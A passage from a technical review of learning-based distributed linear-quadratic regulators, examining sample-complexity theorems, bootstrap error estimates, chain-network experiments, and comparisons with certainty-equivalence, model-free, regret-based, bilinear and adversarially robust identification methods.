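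The oracle is a distributed controller, so a small gap does not show that the design performs nearly as well as the best centralised controller. *Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems* (2023) analyses a controller with an adjustable degree of decentralisation, κ, and proves that its performance gap to the centralised optimum becomes exponentially small as κ grows. The proof requires the number of subsystems within a given distance to grow more slowly than exponentially with that distance, as it does in a chain. Modest neighbourhoods can therefore be enough, but larger ones also increase k.

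### How much data the controller needs

Theorem 4 combines this result with the Lasso guarantee. If no entry of the estimate is wrong by more than e, the spectral norm of the error is at most ke, which supplies a value for ε̄. Under mutual incoherence and the other assumptions of Theorem 1, the required length of the run is then

T of order k⁶ log((n+m)/δ),

and the controller stabilises the network and meets the cost bound with probability at least 1 − δ.

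Theorems 3 and 4 of the preprint give different powers of k. Theorem 4 states the gap as k^1.5 √(log((n+m)/δ)/T) plus a truncation term proportional to kρ⋆^L, but the truncation term in Theorem 3 has k²ρ⋆^L. Substituting ε̄ into Theorem 3 gives k³ for the first term and k² for the second. The k³ also fits the requirement on T, because k³/√T stays bounded only if T grows as k⁶. The proof of Theorem 3 seems to drop another factor of k from the truncation term, where it uses the largest entry of a matrix instead of a column sum. That error would matter little, since with ρ⋆ = 0.5 and k = 4, increasing L by two would compensate for it.

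The k⁶ factor matters much more. Fattahi and colleagues write that the number of samples "can be significantly smaller than the dimension of the system", but this is true only for very large networks. With k = 4 and every constant set to 1, k⁶ log(n+m) falls below n + m only when n + m reaches about 44,000. The actual threshold is higher, because the constant contains (32/min{α, 1−α})², which is at least 4,096.

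A k of 4 is also optimistic, since k now covers the responses as well as A and B. In a chain where every subsystem has an input and each disturbance spreads to two neighbours on either side, each row of A and B together has at most four nonzero entries. But a disturbance can affect five states and five inputs, so k is 10 and the crossover moves to about 17 million dimensions.

### Estimating the size of the model error

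The design requires a numerical value for ε̄, but an engineer can't compute one from the formula in Theorem 4 because its constants depend on the unknown system. Fattahi and colleagues instead estimate ε̄ with the bootstrap, as Dean and colleagues did for least squares in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*.

The computer treats Â and B̂ as the true system and simulates a new run of the same length with fresh noise. It applies the Lasso to the synthetic data and records how far the new estimates are from Â and B̂. After many repetitions, ε̄ is the 95th percentile of these distances. Because the simulated system is very similar to the real one, the estimator's errors on it should be about as large as its errors on the real one.

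This is sensible, but neither theorem covers it. The bootstrap could also be too optimistic when the estimated zero pattern is wrong. If the Lasso wrongly sets a weak but real connection to zero, every synthetic system lacks that connection too, so the bootstrap does not account for the error of missing it.

Dean and colleagues checked their bootstrap only empirically. For mission-critical systems, where such checks are insufficient, they point to their proven error bounds. An engineer can calculate one of these bounds from the data and the noise level if the samples are independent. The controller paper offers no such bound for the Lasso on a single run. This seems the most serious gap between its theorems and the procedure used in its simulations, because the method is meant for power grids and transport networks.

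### Tests on chain networks

Both experiments use chains, in which each subsystem has one state and interacts only with the subsystems next to it. The first tests stability on a chain of eight subsystems. Without control, the chain's most persistent pattern grows by about 1% per step. Fattahi and colleagues gave inputs to five, six, seven or eight randomly chosen subsystems and generated 100 instances for each number, with errors of up to 10% in every entry of Â and B̂. They gave the robust design the exact size of the model error, so this experiment does not test the bootstrap.

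They compared the robust distributed design with two "nominal" designs, which treat the estimates as exact. With five inputs, neither distributed design existed in any instance. The nominal distributed design did not exist or failed to stabilise the system in every instance with six inputs and in 98% with seven. The robust design did better with six, seven and eight inputs. The nominal centralised controller, which has no communication limits, stabilised the system in 70% of instances, and the robust design did better than this too unless there were too few inputs.

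These comparisons probably overstate the robust design's advantage. The nominal distributed design has no slack, so it must stop every disturbance exactly at the edge of its neighbourhood. If the simulation used the zero patterns as printed, this is impossible whenever one of the six interior subsystems lacks an input, because a disturbance from two places away passes through that subsystem. A random choice of seven inputs leaves at least one interior subsystem without an input in 75% of cases, and a choice of six does so in 96%. Most of the nominal failures would then be cases where no such design exists, regardless of model error, so the experiment couldn't separate the benefit of slack from the benefit of robustness.

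The centralised controller's 70% success rate is also surprisingly low. With eight inputs and equal weights on states and inputs, the standard regulator would multiply the slowest pattern by about 0.4 at each step, and errors of 10% could raise this to roughly 0.6. A failure rate of 30% suggests that the objective penalises control effort heavily, which makes nominal designs fragile.

If the robust design problem has no solution, the engineer learns that the model may be too uncertain to use, whereas a nominal design gives no such warning.

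The second experiment runs the full procedure on a chain of 40 subsystems, each with its own input. The chain is barely stable, and its slowest-decaying pattern shrinks by 1% per step, so it needs no initial controller. Fattahi and colleagues estimated A and B from one run, used 500 bootstrap rounds to set ε̄, and designed the controller with L = 4, 8 or 12. The bootstrap value was a reliable upper bound on the true error. The controller performed close to the oracle after 150 steps, whereas k⁶ log(n+m) is about 18,000 for this network even with k = 4.

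However, n + m is only 80 here, so ordinary least squares would also have had enough data for a unique solution. The experiment shows that the procedure works with far less data than the theorem requires, but it does not test the claim that fewer samples than dimensions can be enough.

Raising L from 4 to 8 clearly improved performance, but raising it further to 12 made little difference. The choice of α may partly explain this. Fattahi and colleagues set it to 1.2^−L, which reserves 48% of the allowance for model error at L = 4 but only 11% at L = 12. This seems backwards, since a longer response leaves a smaller remainder for the slack to cover.

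They also timed the algorithm on a laptop, solving the small programs one after another for chains of 20 to 150 subsystems. The running time grew as n to the power 1.004, which agrees well with the near-linear bound. The longest chain has less than a tenth of the 1,600 states in the largest grid they used to test the estimator.

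## How the guarantees compare with other results in learning-based control

Fattahi and colleagues design their distributed controller conservatively, because it has to work for every system near the estimate. A simpler approach is to ignore the model error.

### Treating the estimate as exact

The "nominal" approach from the chain tests, which treats Â and B̂ as exact, is usually called certainty-equivalent control. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that, for a centralised controller, the cost gap is at most proportional to ε² once the model error ε is small enough. The robust designs guarantee only a gap proportional to ε. Since ε typically falls as one over the square root of the amount of data, reducing the guaranteed gap tenfold takes about 10 times as much data with certainty equivalence and 100 times as much with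 the robust designs.

The square appears because the cost is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the control rule K raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that error. The error in K is at most proportional to ε. Take a one-state system with a = 1.1, b = 1 and equal weights on state and input, for which the optimal rule is u = −0.703x. If the estimates of a and b are 1.2 and 0.9, the certainty-equivalent rule is u = −0.843x, and its cost is 3.3% above the optimum. With errors half as large, its cost is 0.8% above the optimum.

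In return, the robust design guarantees stability at much larger errors. In this example, the theorem of Mania and colleagues applies only to errors below about 0.0007, while that of Dean and colleagues applies up to about 0.07. Neither number is a good guide to where the controllers fail, since the certainty-equivalent rule did well at 0.1. But no single tolerance can work for every system. If a = 1 and b = 0.01, an estimate of b = 0 is wrong by only 0.01, yet certainty equivalence produces no controller because the estimated system cannot be stabilised.

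Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important when the model error is moderate and that certainty equivalence is better when the error is small. A designer may be able to get both benefits. Dean and colleagues also tested a version of their design that protected stability but not the cost. With enough data, its robustness constraint no longer has any effect, and the design becomes the certainty-equivalent controller.

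### Learning a distributed controller without a model

Model-free methods adjust the controller directly, without estimating A and B. They change its parameters by a small random amount, run the system and record the cost. They then move the parameters in the opposite direction to the random change, by an amount proportional to the cost. A single move is mostly noise, but changes that lead to a higher cost produce larger moves, so the controller improves on average.

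Furieri, Zheng and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Learning the Globally Optimal Distributed LQ Regulator*, applied this idea to distributed controllers that see only noisy outputs and run for a fixed number of steps. Such methods can get stuck at a stationary point, where the slope of the cost is zero but the cost is not the lowest possible. Furieri and colleagues proved that this cannot happen under quadratic invariance, because the slope is small only when the cost is close to its global minimum. If the controller has d adjustable numbers, their method gets within ε of the best cost, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of runs of order

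d²/(ε²δ⁴),

ignoring logarithms. The dependence on δ is severe, as lowering the chance of failure from 10% to 1% multiplies this bound by 10,000. For a network with n + m = 2,400, the same change raises the run length in Theorem 4 of Fattahi and colleagues by only 23%. The experiment of Furieri and colleagues was also very small, with three states and three adjustable numbers, although the method needed fewer runs there than the theorem suggests.

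The fixed horizon makes the problem easier because every controller then has a finite cost. Over an infinite horizon, the stabilising distributed controllers can form separate regions, as Feng and Lavaei showed in 2019, and small steps cannot cross between them without passing through unstable controllers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Control*, therefore guarantee only that their method approaches a stationary point. The method has to start from a stabilising controller, and they prove that, with high probability, every controller it tries is also stabilising. Their parameter choices imply a total number of steps of order p³max(n, N)/ε⁴, where p is the number of controller parameters, N is the number of local controllers, and ε here limits the squared slope of the cost. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as much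 data.

This method has the advantage of distributing the learning itself. Each local controller stores only its own rule and exchanges single numbers with its neighbours. Fattahi and colleagues' finished controller uses local information, but estimating any one row of A and B requires the recorded states and inputs of the whole network.

Model-free methods also do not need sparse dynamics or mutual incoherence. But both methods need resets, which learning from a single run avoids.

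### Why both "first" claims can stand

Fattahi and colleagues claimed the first end-to-end sample complexity guarantees for distributed optimal control of an unknown system. A few months later, Furieri and colleagues claimed the first such bound for learning globally optimal distributed controllers from outputs. They described the earlier work as not directly comparable.

The two groups study different problems. Fattahi and colleagues assume that the controllers can measure the state, and they treat an infinite horizon. They also restrict the system responses, whereas Furieri and colleagues restrict the map from measurements to inputs. That map is K = Φ_uΦ_x⁻¹, which can be dense even when the responses are sparse, because the inverse of a sparse matrix is usually dense. A controller with sparse responses can still run locally, but its parts have to exchange estimates of the disturbances.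 If each part may use only a fixed set of measurements, such a controller may violate that limit.

The claim by Fattahi and colleagues should still be read narrowly. Li and colleagues point out that Gagrani and Nayyar already proved a finite-time guarantee in 2018, for an algorithm in which every agent stores and updates a model of the whole system. That guarantee concerns regret, the performance lost to learning during operation, rather than the amount of data needed to design a controller once.

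### Learning while controlling

Theorem 4 covers a controller that an engineer designs once, after a probing phase. It does not count the cost of the probing. Regret does, because it adds up the extra cost from the first step onwards:

Regret(T) = Σ (c(t) − J⋆),

where c(t) is the quadratic cost at step t, J⋆ is the long-run average cost of the best controller, and the sum runs over T steps. A fixed controller whose average cost is slightly too high has regret that grows in proportion to T. If regret grows only as √T, the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero.

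How fast a design improves with data determines how much probing is worthwhile. Suppose an engineer probes for the first S steps of a T-step run, which adds regret proportional to S, then uses one controller for the rest. If that controller's cost gap is 1/√S, total regret is about S + T/√S. This is smallest when S is about T^(2/3), and regret then also grows as T^(2/3). If the gap is 1/S, the best choice of S makes regret grow as √T. Mania and colleagues give the same two rates for adaptive versions of the robust and certainty-equivalent designs, respectively. Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, ignoring constants.

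Ye, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators with √T Regret*, obtained the √T rate for distributed controllers, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm first applies random inputs and estimates the system by least squares. It then makes each input a weighted sum of past disturbances, much as in system level synthesis, and adjusts the weights as new data arrive. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in T even for a centralised controller, so the communication limits do not worsen the rate. This is surprising because an earlier analysis of certainty equivalence for distributed controllers had found a slower rate than in the centralised case.

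Ye and colleagues mainly assume that information travels through the network at least as fast as the physical effects do. For other communication patterns, they compare their algorithm with a particular suboptimal controller, because nobody knows the optimal one. They also assume that the system is stable or has a known stabilising controller, and that the designer knows which parts of the network can affect each other. They chose this last assumption over sparse estimation, whose extra assumptions they consider restrictive and hard to check in practice. Their bound also contains factors polynomial in the other problem parameters, so it has no counterpart to the logarithmic dependence on n + m.

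A regret bound is not necessarily a stronger guarantee than Theorem 4. The bound of Ye and colleagues limits the expected total regret, which can be small even if the control cost is very high at a few steps.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fattahi and colleagues | Measured state, sparse system, mutual incoherence, stable or with a known stabilising controller | Stability and a cost near that of the oracle distributed controller | One run of order k⁶ log(n+m) |
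| Mania and colleagues | Centralised controller, very small model error | Stability and a cost gap proportional to ε² | Gap falls as 1/N for N samples |
| Furieri and colleagues | Noisy outputs, finite horizon, quadratic invariance, repeated runs | Cost within ε of the global optimum | Order d²/(ε²δ⁴) runs |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed local rules, initial stabilising controller, restarts | Approach to a stationary point, with stable controllers throughout | Order p³max(n, N)/ε⁴ steps |
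| Ye and colleagues | Measured state, known network, fast communication, stable or with a known stabilising controller | Expected regret of order √T | One run, with learning throughout |

Only Fattahi and colleagues prove a data requirement that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. But they need the strongest assumptions about the system's structure, and the factor k⁶ in their requirement can outweigh the benefit of logarithmic growth.

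### Hidden states, unknown inputs and bilinear dynamics

Later work relaxes several assumptions behind the estimation step. Fattahi's 2020 method needs only outputs, which may be noisy mixtures of the states. It estimates how strongly each output responds to each input one step later, two steps later and so on. In a stable system these responses fade exponentially, so most are close to zero even if A and B are dense. The Lasso can exploit this, and the required run length again grows only as a power of the logarithm of the system's size, provided the stability constants do not grow with the size.

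One drawback is that the error bound falls only as the fourth root of the run length, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The estimates are also harder to use for designing a controller, because outputs determine A and B only up to a change of coordinates, which can turn a sparse system into a dense one. The distributed design relies on the pattern of zeros in these matrices, so Fattahi's estimates cannot simply replace those from the 2019 Lasso.

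In *BLISS*, Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026) consider a system whose inputs are unknown but mostly zero, as when rare faults strike a few components. They look for matrices A and B and inputs that reproduce the recorded states, while keeping the inputs small and minimizing the volume spanned by the columns of B. If the states and inputs vary enough in the right directions, this recovers A exactly, and B and the inputs up to scaling and reordering. In simulations with 100 states and 25 inputs, recovery changed sharply from failure to success as the runs became longer and the inputs sparser. The theory assumes measured states and no noise, and does not yet specify how long a run must be.

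Both extensions keep the dynamics linear. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) surveys bilinear systems, in which inputs also multiply states. In a circuit with an adjustable resistor, for example, the effect of changing the resistance depends on the present voltage. The survey's theorem for measured states guarantees accurate least-squares estimates from one run if the system is stable under every sequence of the probing inputs.

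The amount of data required grows roughly with the number of unknowns per state variable, which is m + (m + 1)n. A system with 1,600 states and 800 inputs has about 1.28 million unknowns per state variable, compared with 2,400 in the linear case. A sparse method might need much less data, but this theorem does not use sparsity.

Control can also become harder. If a sensor measures the product of a current and the applied voltage, setting the voltage to zero makes the measurement useless. The controller then has to choose inputs partly for the information they produce, so designing the state estimator and the controller separately reduces performance. Sattar and colleagues list combined learning and control of bilinear systems as an open problem.

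### Disturbances chosen by an adversary

Theorem 1 assumes that the disturbances are random, independent over time and zero on average. An attacker could instead choose them after watching the system. Least squares is vulnerable to this because a few very large errors dominate the sum of squares.

Suppose that x(t+1) = ax(t) except at one step in ten, when an attacker changes the result. The true a fits the other nine steps exactly, so estimators that minimise the sum of absolute errors can often recover it, however large the attacks are. *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends this idea to linear systems with hidden states. It proves exact recovery if the effect of each input disappears after a fixed number of steps, and a bounded error for other systems. The probability of an attack at each step must be small, of order one over the number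 of past inputs in the model. *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that recovery is faster and errors are smaller when the estimator minimises the lengths of the error vectors instead of the sums of their absolute entries.

*On the Sharp Input-Output Analysis of Nonlinear Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proves that this estimator achieves the optimal error for a class of nonlinear systems, even if the disturbances are correlated and have a nonzero average. However, if an attacker fully controls the disturbance at every step, no method can identify the system.

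Ordinary noise makes the problem harder, since the true system no longer fits any step exactly. *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026) shows that an attacker can prevent a broad class of standard convex estimators from converging to the true system when attacks are added to persistent symmetric noise. This class includes the Huber estimator, which squares small errors but not large ones. According to *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes* (2026), the Huber estimator's error still falls as 1/√T for linear models under independent noise, if small noise values are sufficiently common, and stays bounded under sparse attacks.

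A bounded estimation error could still be enough for robust control, since the stability proof holds for any estimator whose error stays below ε̄. But ε̄ would have to be small enough for the design problem to have a solution, and the cost guarantee would still assume random disturbances.

### Stability does not keep a system within its limits

Theorem 4 guarantees stability and a low average cost, but neither prevents the state from occasionally exceeding a safety limit. Suppose a controller halves the state at each step, and the disturbances are Gaussian with variance 1. The system is very stable, but the state is outside the range from −3 to 3 in about 9 of every 1,000 steps. A better controller would reduce this number but could not make it zero, because Gaussian disturbances can be arbitrarily large.

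Probing makes such violations more common. If the engineer adds input noise with variance 1 to this system (with b = 1), the state is outside the same range in about 66 of every 1,000 steps. Less noise would cause fewer violations but provide less information about B. Theorem 1 allows bounded probing noise, while the controller paper assumes Gaussian noise for the end-to-end result.

Hard limits on states and inputs require a different design problem, usually with bounded disturbances. *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu, Matni and Recht, 2019) enforces such limits during and after probing, but for a centralised controller. Furieri and colleagues leave safety constraints to future work. Sojoudi later studied a softer version with Pfrommer, Gautam and Zhou in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2022),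 which uses a predictive controller to limit the probability of unsafe states during learning on a linear system.

Another gap in the guarantees is nonlinearity. The linear grid model, for example, replaces the sine of each angle difference with the difference itself, which overstates the flow along a line by about 4% at 0.5 radians and 19% at 1 radian. Stability of the linear model is therefore weak evidence that the grid will stay stable after a large fault, when angle differences can grow far beyond their normal range.

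The guarantees also assume that A and B never change. A single small change does not threaten stability if the new system is still within ε̄ of the estimate. But losing a major power line could easily move the system further than ε̄ from the estimate, and the procedure has no step for detecting this or for choosing when to learn again. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Sojoudi and colleagues, addresses a related problem by analysing how a learning agent should balance training time against how fast its environment changes.
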